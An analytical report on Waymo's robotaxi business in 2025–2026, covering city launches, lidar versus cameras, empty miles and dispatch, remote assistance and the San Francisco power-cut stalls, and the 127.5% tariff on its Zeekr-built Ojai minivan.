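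A car may also fail to handle a hazard that Waymo can simulate. One of the February examples was a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo paused service in five cities after a software patch failed to keep its cars out of standing water, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*.

### Opening a city, with Denver as an example

Waymo followed its usual stages in Denver, starting in September 2025 with cars that collected three-dimensional data on the city's streets. The company moves gradually from manual mapping to tests with a specialist at the wheel. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Denver bumped a parked pickup after a person in the car had switched off the automation to move closer to the kerb.

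By mid-August, a couple of dozen cars had been carrying employees around Denver for more than a month without a specialist, The Colorado Sun reported. Waymo was also preparing depots for charging and cleaning, and the fire department had planned training on how to deal with a driverless car in its way. The first invited riders followed on September 1, about a year after the first cars appeared.

The first service area was about 50 square miles. Chris Bonelli, the Waymo manager who took The Colorado Sun for a ride, called the approach "land and expand". Waymo starts with downtown and the surrounding neighbourhoods and adds territory later, as it did in Phoenix. In Minneapolis, Waymo planned to start even smaller, testing first in the downtown core, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025).

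Most of the driving skill carries over from one city to the next. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how Waymo compares the system's driving in a new city with a baseline from places where it already works, looks for differences and trains the system on those that matter. According to the paper, each new city brings fewer such differences. Waymo includes the changes in regular software releases, so work done for one city can help in another. Experience also carries over between generations of hardware, so Waymo needed fewer miles to train the Ojai's system.

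For each new city, Waymo needs a new map and new evidence that the system is safe on its streets. Weather can require separate preparation. Before opening in Denver, Waymo trained for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, Quartz reported. A new vehicle model also needs supervised testing, even in a city Waymo already serves, because its size, brakes and sensor positions differ. In Munich, the system also has to handle German road signs and the rule that traffic from the right goes first at unmarked junctions. Waymo has allowed more than a year there between the first manual drives and the public opening.

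The manual stage may provide training data as well as a map. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching others drive were as useful for training as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's staff. A car that is mapping Munich passes thousands of local drivers, and on this evidence their habits are useful training data. However, the study used only recordings made by Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show how well footage from other sources would work.

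Waymo decides when to move from one stage to the next, subject to any permits it needs. Bonelli said the company has to meet "stringent internal safety and rider quality statistics" before it opens to the public. Because these standards are internal, outsiders cannot check how strict they are or whether Waymo applied the same ones in Denver and San Antonio.

### Lidar and maps, or cameras

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and don't use lidar. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a fool's errand, while Waymo's chief holds the opposite view (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026).

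The argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, so a good enough network should be able to as well, and cameras can see in every direction without getting tired. They are also cheap enough to put in every car a company sells, so Tesla can gather recordings from far more vehicles than Waymo owns. With one main kind of sensor, engineers also have less trouble resolving conflicts between sensors. From this point of view, adding lidar means paying extra to measure what software can already estimate.

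Lidar measures the distance to an object whether or not the software recognises it. A camera system has to infer distance from an image, and it is most likely to be wrong about objects unlike those it was trained on. More importantly, lidar and cameras fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to fail together. This matters more in a robotaxi than in a driver-assistance system, because nobody is at the wheel to correct rare errors. Lidar has also become much cheaper as carmakers have begun to put it in consumer vehicles, which has narrowed the price gap with cameras.

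Waymo says more than 200 million driverless miles have made it clear that cameras alone are not enough. Those miles are strong evidence that a car with cameras, lidar, radar and maps can drive itself, but they cannot show that lidar was necessary, because Waymo has no comparable fleet without it. A convincing test would compare the crash rates of unsupervised fleets with and without lidar over many millions of miles in similar places.

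Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October, though Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The Austin figure makes it harder to dismiss cameras as a dead end, but mileage doesn't measure how safe the rides were or how much human help the cars had.

Waymo also objects to Tesla's route, which is to improve a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver. Waymo's August post called this approach a "false summit" without naming Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark as aimed at the company. Waymo argues that a supervising human steps in before a mistake has consequences, so the developer never learns what the car would have done. This is a good reason to distrust supervised miles as proof of safety, but a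 weaker reason to dismiss them as training data, since Waymo's own scaling study used only miles driven by people.

Companies are similarly divided over maps. Waymo values them because a car can use them when it cannot see the lane markings, and because its computer can devote its processing to whatever has changed. But mapping each new city takes work, and a map goes out of date when a road crew moves a lane. Sacra's *Generalizable Driving Models Enable Expansion*, an investor research report, argues that newer systems can do without months of local mapping. Its main example is Wayve, which took one driving model to 506 cities.

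Wayve's tour is good evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar streets, but much weaker evidence that it could carry passengers there without a human driver. Wayve's own hire cars in London still have safety drivers. Even without the map, Waymo would still have needed most of the steps it went through in Denver, including supervised tests, depots, training for the fire service and weeks of driverless trips with employees before it opened to the public.

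## Dispatch, empty miles and remote help

In September 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 18 rides a day each. Between rides, a car waited, drove to the next passenger or went back to a depot, where people cleaned and charged it. In California that summer, the cars drove almost as many miles empty as they did with passengers. Staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines responded to requests for help from the cars, usually within seconds. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many requests came in at once that the staff could not keep up.

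### From a booking to a car

Waymo divides the California miles it reports to the CPUC into three periods. In the first, the car has no ride assigned and is waiting or moving to a better place to wait. In the second, it is on its way to pick up a passenger. In the third, the passenger is aboard. Empty miles are the miles driven in the first two periods.

A booking moves a car from the first period to the second. Waymo has not published how its software picks the car. Sending the nearest one can make other passengers wait longer. Suppose car A is two minutes from a passenger and car B is three. A second passenger then books, four minutes from car A and twelve from car B. If car A goes to the first passenger and car B to the second, their waits add up to 14 minutes. Swapping the cars cuts the total to seven. Dispatch software can find such swaps by assigning cars to several bookings at once.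 It also has to check that a car has enough charge for the trip.

After a drop-off, the software decides whether the car should park or drive towards the next likely booking. Driving adds empty miles but can shorten the next pickup. A wrong choice can waste electricity and lose rides. In the last quarter of 2025, people in California requested 3.9 million trips, according to Robotaxi Tracker, and about 175,000 went unfulfilled. Requests can go unfulfilled even when cars are idle if those cars are in the wrong neighbourhood.

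In Austin and Atlanta, Uber matches passengers with cars, and someone who requests one of its standard ride types may get a Waymo or a human driver. Unlike Waymo's own app, Uber can send a human driver when the nearest robotaxi is far away. Under the terms the companies announced in 2024, Uber also handles cleaning, repairs and the depots in both cities, while Waymo handles the driving and roadside help.

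Lyft's main job in Nashville is maintaining Waymo's cars and running the depot, which its fleet-management subsidiary Flexdrive does under a September 2025 agreement. Riders could book through Waymo's own app from April 2026 and through Lyft's from late August. Both apps now use the same cars, so a booking in one can mean a longer wait for a passenger in the other.

### Depots, charging and cleaning

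Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 170 miles a day for each of the 2,100 or more cars it had in San Francisco and Los Angeles, enough that most electric cars would need charging every day or two. Each trip to a charger takes the car out of service and usually adds empty miles, so a depot close to the busiest streets is worth more than a cheaper one on the edge of the city.

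A car that gets stuck may run out of power before it can reach a charger. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, a park at the northern tip of the city, stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A human driver who saw the battery running low could have left early or refused the trip into the crowd. A dispatch system can do the same only if it predicts the jam or keeps enough charge in reserve.

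Depots also depend on the local grid. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said the San Francisco power cut had reached its own facilities, so it began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. This was two hours before requests from the cars overwhelmed the remote staff.

Cleaning is harder to schedule than charging, because there is no driver to notice a mess or discourage passengers from making one. Remote staff can check whether a cabin is clean when the car sends a request, and depot workers then clean up any mess. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed an anonymous contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, who described finding human faeces, and worse, on the back seats. The interview ran in Bay Area Current, a left-wing magazine openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker's account can't show how often this happens. But the problem is plausible, and King (2026), in *Puke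 And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, also blamed the absence of a driver to deter bad behaviour.

Waymo says it also employs or pays for mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, facilities managers and professional drivers who test the system. It describes these as "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities it serves but gives no total.

### Rides per car

Half a million rides a week is about 71,400 a day, or 18 for each of 4,000 cars. That average hides a large difference between California and everywhere else. The CPUC's count for September and the number of cars in Bloomberg's fleet table allow a rough split:

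| | Rides a day | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 51,000 | 2,100 | 24 |
| Other states | 20,400 | 1,900 | 11 |
| Total | 71,400 | 4,000 | 18 |

The fleet figures and the total of half a million rides a week are minimums. If California had 2,300 cars and the national fleet stayed at 4,000, daily rides per car would fall to 22 in California and rise to 12 elsewhere. If the national total were 530,000 to 550,000 rides a week, cars outside California would have given 13 to 15 rides a day each. In both cases, California's cars would still have given more rides a day than cars elsewhere.

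Much of the gap probably comes from the age of the services. In September only invited riders could book in Denver and Las Vegas, and Houston had been open to everyone for just a few weeks. Distance also matters, because cars in a thinly covered region such as Phoenix drive farther between passengers. The newer cities should catch up if age is the main reason, but they may not if it is that people in San Francisco have more use for a taxi.

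Waymo's cars were about as busy in February, when the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week from 3,000 cars, or 19 a day each. Over the next seven months, it added about 1,000 cars and nine cities, and rides grew roughly in line with the fleet.

Even a busy robotaxi spends much of the day between passengers. Abdelhalim (2026) calculated in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that the average gap between trips in California had shrunk to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. The average since August 2023 was 28.6 minutes. At 24 rides a day, 18-minute gaps would add up to about seven hours.

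### Nearly half of the miles are empty

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the second. The ride figures allow a check on that share. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles, which makes 17.3 million miles with a passenger. Subtracting those from the total of 33.3 million leaves 16.0 million empty miles, or 48%. The same calculation works for the second quarter, with the total miles worked back from Hubbard's figure of 18% growth:

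| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Average ride (miles) | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Total miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
| Empty share | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The cars drove about 5 million more miles than in the spring, and more than 4 million of those were empty. Because rides were longer, the empty share would have dropped to about 39% if the cars had still averaged 2.7 empty miles per ride.

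The increase reversed a slow improvement. Abdelhalim found from the same CPUC reports that only 36% of Waymo's miles carried a passenger in August 2023, the first month of commercial service in San Francisco. From mid-2025, the share was between 55% and 57%. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 over the same 29 months. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found that 44% of miles were empty between January 2024 and September 2025, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*.

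Most of the increase in empty miles came from cars with no ride assigned. Hubbard reported that those miles rose by 50% in one quarter. If the average drive to a pickup stayed the same length, cars with no ride assigned drove about 13 million of the third quarter's 16 million empty miles, and the average drive to a pickup was well under a mile. Waymo's main inefficiency is therefore the driving its cars do before they are assigned a ride.

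### Why the empty share rose

Hubbard suggests three explanations, which can all be partly true: too many cars for the demand, preparations for new territory, and the aftermath of the pause in freeway driving.

The first explanation fits the timing best, because rides were weak in July and August while Waymo kept adding cars. But surplus cars can park, so Waymo must also have kept them moving, perhaps to spread them out or because it had nowhere to put them. The fleet counts are too coarse to confirm this explanation. Monthly mileage would be a better test. If a shortage of passengers was the cause, the empty share should have dropped in September, when rides recovered.

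Expansion probably accounts for some of the rise. San Diego opened during the quarter, and Waymo enlarged its Los Angeles and Bay Area territory soon afterwards. Cars may well have driven the new streets without passengers first. But San Diego alone is too small to explain the increase, because Waymo had only dozens of cars there. Fifty cars driving 170 miles a day for the whole quarter would cover less than 800,000 miles, under a fifth of the extra miles without a ride assigned. The additions in Los Angeles and the Bay Area would have to explain most of the rest, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how much its cars drove there before opening.

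Waymo's freeway pause is a weaker explanation. It lasted from May to the end of July, so it affected the second quarter at least as much as the third, yet the empty share in the second quarter was lower than in late 2025. The pause could still have mattered if cars ended up in the wrong places while freeway access gradually returned. But that problem would be temporary, so a high empty share in the fourth quarter would count against this explanation.

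### Human drivers also drive empty

Uber and Lyft drivers also drive many miles without a passenger. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate by Henao and colleagues that more than 40% of the miles in conventional ride-hailing are empty. Waymo's share of empty miles was close to that in the second quarter of 2026 and somewhat higher in the third.

The comparison is loose because the human figure is several years old and has no upper limit, and because human drivers decide for themselves when to work and where to wait. Many go home when business is slow. Waymo owns or controls its cars around the clock, so it has more reason to keep them available at quiet hours. But it can direct the whole fleet from one system, which should make it better at avoiding wasted miles. So far the California data show no clear advantage.

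An empty robotaxi takes up as much road as an empty Uber. The main ways to reduce this waste are to have more riders in the same area, so that the next passenger is closer, or to get strangers to share a car. Sharing looks unlikely if present habits continue, since Abdelhalim found about 1.4 passengers per trip throughout the study. Empty miles also raise Waymo's cost per ride, partly because cars need remote help when empty too.

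### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, the car asks and a person answers, while the car keeps doing the driving. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned seven self-driving companies, gives the fullest public account. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane or a traffic light that is out. It sends a request, sometimes even when it could carry on without help.
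2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. Some agents may only check whether a cabin is clean or occupied, while others may suggest a path.
3. The agent looks at the scene, including live pictures from the car's outside cameras. Meanwhile the car keeps working on the problem, and in the "vast majority" of cases it finds its own answer first.
4. If the car still needs help, the agent answers the question or proposes a path.
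5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect and can follow, delay or reject it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from another city.

In Waymo's example of the fifth step, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and rejoined traffic as the agent had suggested.

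Agents do not watch the cars continuously, and they cannot steer, brake or accelerate them, with one exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this function only in training. Waymo denies in its letter that it has ever used remote driving, although Stumpf wrote in October that it needs "teleoperators" to steer cars out of traffic jams. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

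The delay in the connection explains why Waymo leaves the driving to the car. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippines. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, before the agent can react. That would be a serious handicap for someone steering, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question. The senator's office therefore puts too much weight on the gap between the two figures, and the research it cites on dangerous delays concerns remote driving.

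Its stronger criticism is that a car may follow bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Waymo's safeguard works best when an agent suggests a path that would hit something, because the car can detect the object itself. It works less well when the car requests help interpreting a scene, because a car that is already uncertain has little basis for overruling a wrong answer.

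### The people who answer

Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, including everyone on the Event Response Team, the senior group that handles crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing. In the letters that Markey's office collected from seven companies, only Waymo reported having remote staff abroad. Aurora, for example, which runs driverless trucks, has all of its remote specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania.

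Agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. Agents in both countries need a clean driving record and must pass a test for each kind of request. They retrain every six months and lose their certification immediately if they make a mistake. In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed industry guidelines for remote assistance. This audit of procedures is evidence about training, but it doesn't measure how often agents give the wrong answer.

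Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, though some reports have treated 70 as the whole workforce. With 4,000 cars in September, Waymo would have needed about 93 agents on duty to keep the same ratio, but it has not published a newer number. Waymo refused to give Markey its staffing ratios, calling them trade secrets, although its post includes the two figures needed to calculate an average.

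With one agent for every 43 cars, Waymo's cars seem to drive without help most of the time. Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since shut down, needed 1.5 workers per car, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). That figure may include a wider range of support staff than Waymo's, so the real difference could be smaller.

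Waymo and the six other companies also refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped, according to Hubbard, who used CPUC data. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for every 206 miles. At 170 miles a day, the average car would make about five such stops every six days. The figure excludes requests that the car resolved without stopping, so total requests must be higher.

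The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Waymo told Markey that system improvements had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile over time. The flat stop rate doesn't refute that, because stops differ from requests and six months is a short period. But if the rate per mile holds, Waymo's need for remote staff will grow with its mileage, including its empty mileage.

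### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but some requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding and waited at the junction for the answer. On a normal day, the wait is a few seconds.

According to Waymo's CPUC filing, the first lights went out at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

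The system worked all afternoon and then failed quickly because remote assistance relies on the cars needing help at different times. Once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the queue keeps growing. In an invented example, each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 agents can give 140 a minute. If the cars send 160 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. Waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

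Waymo counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.

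That was still an exceptional load, averaging 145 stops an hour in one part of one city. This is about twice the average for the whole of California in the third quarter of 2026, if the later data use the same definition. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two. Waymo argues that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, and that its cars crossed 7,000 dark junctions without incident. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. That is probably right for the city as a whole, but it doesn't excuse the blocking of emergency crews by Waymo's cars.

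Waymo cars hindered at least three emergency responses, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, KQED reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The hotline and the cars' requests for remote help had failed at the same time, so the city could not easily get a stuck car moved. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

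Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send, as well as answer them faster. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights spike. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce requests for confirmation. These measures are a better remedy than hiring alone, because Waymo could not afford enough agents to answer every car in a city at once, but they are specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a large evacuation could produce different requests from just as many cars.

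A more general safeguard is to have fewer cars on the road when remote staff are busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its agents' workload in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo suspended its service in December, but almost an hour after the surge began. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say when it would have more capacity for emergencies. They also would not commit to the fire and emergency departments' request to feed the city's "avoid the area" alerts into the cars' software.

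## The Chinese-built minivan and the tariff on it

In August 2026 Waymo still had about 3,700 Jaguar I-Paces, according to 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Electrek. It could not order more because Jaguar discontinued the model in 2024, and Waymo received its last ones in 2025, as Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* explains. To expand its fleet, Waymo needed another car, and the Ojai minivan was the one it had ready. The United States charges a duty of 127.5% of the Ojai's declared value. The Ojai is probably still cheaper than the Jaguar was, but the size of the saving depends on hardware costs that Waymo doesn't publish.

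### A minivan designed before the tariffs

Waymo chose its supplier when the tariff was much lower. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) dates the partnership to 2021. Geely's engineering centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, developed the vehicle as a robotaxi from the start, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). An early concept, the M-Vision, appeared in 2022.

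Until September 2024, the combined US duty on most electric cars from China was 27.5%, or $10,450 on a vehicle worth $38,000. The duty on the same vehicle is now $48,450. The increases since then have therefore added $38,000, the vehicle's full value, to the cost of each minivan.

By the time the rates rose, Waymo had designed its sixth-generation hardware around the Zeekr platform. Newmobility.news suggests that abandoning the Ojai might have cost even more than the tariff. It gives no figures, but the argument is plausible because a different car would have meant adapting the hardware and repeating the supervised tests while Waymo was running out of new Jaguars.

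The minivan also suits the work. Its sliding doors leave a wide opening with no pillar in the middle, and its steering wheel is removable. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) reports a 93-kilowatt-hour battery. At three miles per kilowatt-hour, the minivan would travel about 280 miles on a charge, less whatever the computers and air conditioning use. Waymo's cars in California averaged about 170 miles a day that summer.

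### From Ningbo to Mesa

Zeekr builds the vehicles in Ningbo, a port city in eastern China. The body, battery and cabin are Zeekr's. The vehicles travel by ship to the Port of Los Angeles, then go to Waymo's factory in Mesa, Arizona. They arrive without the self-driving sensors and computers or the equipment for connecting to a mobile network.

Waymo installs the Waymo Driver in Mesa with Magna, a Canadian company that makes parts and whole cars for other brands. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said in *Here Comes Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* (2026) that the company was working towards producing tens of thousands of driverless-ready vehicles a year.

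Installing the Waymo Driver in Arizona keeps its value out of the duty on the minivan, which is based on the vehicle's value when it crosses the border. If Zeekr installed $25,000 worth of hardware in Ningbo, the duty could rise by almost $32,000. That is an upper limit because US-made parts that return inside a foreign product can qualify for relief.

Waymo could not have avoided the duty by finishing the car in a foreign trade zone, a US site where companies can store or process imports before paying duty. Manufacturers sometimes use these zones to pay the rate for the finished product when it is lower than the rate for its parts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Import Duties on Certain Automobiles* (2025) rules this out for imported cars, which keep the rate that applied when they entered the zone.

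### More than 3,200 imports, about 300 in service

Forbes published the most detailed count of the imports on August 2, 2026, based on bills of lading (documents that list a ship's cargo) analysed by the trade-data company ImportGenius. Zeekr had sent more than 3,200 vehicles through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, more than 2,600 of them in 2026. The bills list the model as the CM1e, Zeekr's internal name for the Ojai's base vehicle.

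The total is a minimum, because ImportGenius counted only documents that named Zeekr or the model. Waymo has not confirmed the total, and the records don't name Waymo as the recipient. But Zeekr has no other known US customer for the vehicle, so it is fairly safe to attribute the imports to Waymo. The number surprised people in the industry, who had expected the tariff to limit Waymo to about 1,000 imports, according to 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026).

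Only about 300 of the minivans were carrying passengers in August. Some reports that month still put the number at "more than 100", which was Waymo's figure from the launch in May. Many of the others were at the Mesa factory, though the counts there varied:

| Report, August 2026 | Ojais at Mesa |
|---|---|
| CleanTechnica | about 500 |
| Electrek, cited by Gizmodo | more than 600, finished |
| Electrek, summarised by 凤凰网 | nearly 1,000 |

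The number may have grown during the month, or the last figure may include vehicles Waymo hadn't finished. Besides the 1,000 at Mesa and the 300 in service, about 1,900 of the imports were somewhere else. They could have been on the way from the port, in depots in other cities, or being tested. With so many vehicles in storage, the import count is a poor guide to the number of vehicles passengers could book.

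Waymo may have imported the vehicles so far ahead of use for several reasons. Until August 14, it could not charge for rides in the Ojai in California, its largest market, so it had little reason to put the vehicles on the road there quickly. The factory may also have processed vehicles more slowly than ships delivered them, or Waymo may have wanted vehicles in the country before the federal government changed the rules again. The stock at Mesa can partly distinguish between the first two explanations. If permission was the main obstacle, the stock should have fallen quickly after August 14, whereas a slow factory would have kept it high.

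### The rate is 127.5%

News reports disagree about the tariff even when they rely on the same Forbes article. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* credits Forbes with 127.5%, as do Electrek and Newmobility.news. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis despite 102.5% tariffs* (2026) also cites Forbes but has the lower rate, which CleanTechnica uses as well. Forbes may have revised its figure after publication, or some reporters may have worked out the rate for themselves. In either case, official documents support 127.5%, which is the sum of three duties:

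| Duty | Legal basis | At this rate since | Rate | On $38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty on cars | US tariff schedule | before the recent increases | 2.5% | $950 |
| Duty on Chinese electric cars | Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | September 27, 2024 | 100% | $38,000 |
| Duty on imported cars | Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | April 3, 2025 | 25% | $9,500 |
| Total | | | 127.5% | $48,450 |

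The 2.5% is the base rate for cars from most trading partners. World Trade Scanner's *CBP Issues Updated Entry Filing Guidance on Replacement Duties* (2025) uses it in a customs example for a Japanese car. The old combined rate of 27.5% on Chinese electric cars was this base rate plus a Section 301 duty of 25%.

Section 301 allows the US government to respond to foreign trade practices it considers unfair, in this case China's policies on technology transfer and intellectual property. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 301 Four-Year Review Modifications* (2024) told importers to apply the new 100% rate to goods entering from September 27, 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Keeps 100% Tariff on Covered EVs From China During Trade Review* (2026) confirms that the duty on covered electric cars rose from 25% on that date.

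Section 232 allows the president to restrict imports on grounds of national security. President Trump used it in March 2025 to put a 25% tariff on passenger vehicles from all countries, and the proclamation explicitly includes minivans. It also covers the tariff line for electric cars, 8703.80.00. The Ojai falls in this category even without its sensors and computers, because US tariff rules classify an unfinished article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's essential character.

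The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts Into the United States* (2025), makes the 25% tariff payable "in addition to any other duties". A later order stopped some tariffs from stacking on the same product, so a car that pays the 25% no longer owes the separate duties on steel and aluminium. It still owes the ordinary duty and any Section 301 duty, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Executive Order 14289 Addressing Certain Tariffs on Imported Articles* (2025).

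Each duty is a percentage of the same customs value, so the rates are added together. If each duty also applied to the duties before it, the total would be about 156%.

The 102.5% figure leaves out the 25% duty on imported cars, which raises the total to 127.5%. The lower figure was correct in late 2024, after the Section 301 increase and before the car duty, but most of the Ojais arrived later. Even 127.5% is too low for some of the vehicles that arrived in 2025, because customs also collected an emergency opioid-related duty on Chinese goods at the time.

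The Supreme Court has since struck down the emergency tariffs. The temporary 10% tariff that replaced them in February 2026 did not apply to vehicles, according to EY's *US implements global 10% import tariff under Section 122* (2026). Further duties aimed at goods made with forced labour took effect on July 24, at 10% or 12.5% depending on the country, but Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* (2026) lists cars already under Section 232 among the exclusions. The Ojai's rate therefore stayed at 127.5% while tariffs on many other Chinese goods changed.

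The tariff could still change. In October the US Trade Representative kept the 100% duty in place during a second four-year review and set no date for a decision. In late November the US government proposed raising duties by 15% to 20% on goods from 14 economies including China, as The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported. If the new duties exempt cars under Section 232, as the July ones did, Waymo will pay nothing extra. Otherwise, each Ojai would cost another $5,700 to $7,600.

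### What an Ojai costs Waymo

According to Carscoops, US import declarations put the value of the vehicle at around $38,000. Estimates of the sixth-generation hardware range from just under $20,000 to about $25,000. The cost of a car then works out as follows:

| | At 102.5% | At 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Duty | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Landed cost | $76,950 | $86,450 |
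| With $20,000 of hardware | $96,950 | $106,450 |
| With $25,000 of hardware | $101,950 | $111,450 |

The choice of rate changes the cost by $9,500 a vehicle. At the correct rate, the duty is more than 40% of the total and about twice the cost of the self-driving hardware. Without the duty, an Ojai would cost $58,000 to $63,000. The totals exclude shipping and installing and testing the equipment.

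The Next Web reported a much lower duty in May. It said the tariff applied to a value of only $10,000 to $20,000 because Waymo imports stripped-down bodies. The import declarations contradict this. The article's own price of about $38,000 for the base vehicle also contradicts it, because Zeekr could not normally declare half the price Waymo pays.

The declared value also suggests that Waymo bears most of the tariff. It is close to the $39,000 that the model sells for in China, so Zeekr does not seem to have cut its price much to offset the tariff. The comparison is rough because the Chinese price is for a version sold to private buyers. An official study cited by EconoTimes similarly found that US importers bore nearly all the cost of Section 301 tariffs between 2018 and 2021.

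The duty on the 2,600 vehicles that arrived in the first seven months of 2026 comes to about $126 million, less than 1% of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February. Waymo can afford that at this scale, though how much the duty adds to the cost of a ride depends on how long each minivan stays in service.

#### Morgan Stanley's estimates

Morgan Stanley estimated that an Ojai costs about $125,000 and an I-Pace robotaxi about $200,000. Its figure for the Ojai is $13,500 to $18,500 above the totals in the table. Shipping, installation and testing could explain the difference, as could a higher estimate for the hardware. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that an Ojai ready for service costs between $105,000 and $125,000.

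The figure for the Jaguar is harder to reconcile with the other available figures. The Next Web puts the base car at $75,000, which leaves $125,000 for the fifth-generation hardware and installing it. It also reports that the new hardware costs less than half as much as the old. If the old hardware cost only a little over twice as much as the new, or about $40,000, an I-Pace would have cost about $115,000 before installation. An Ojai costs $106,000 to $111,000, also before installation.

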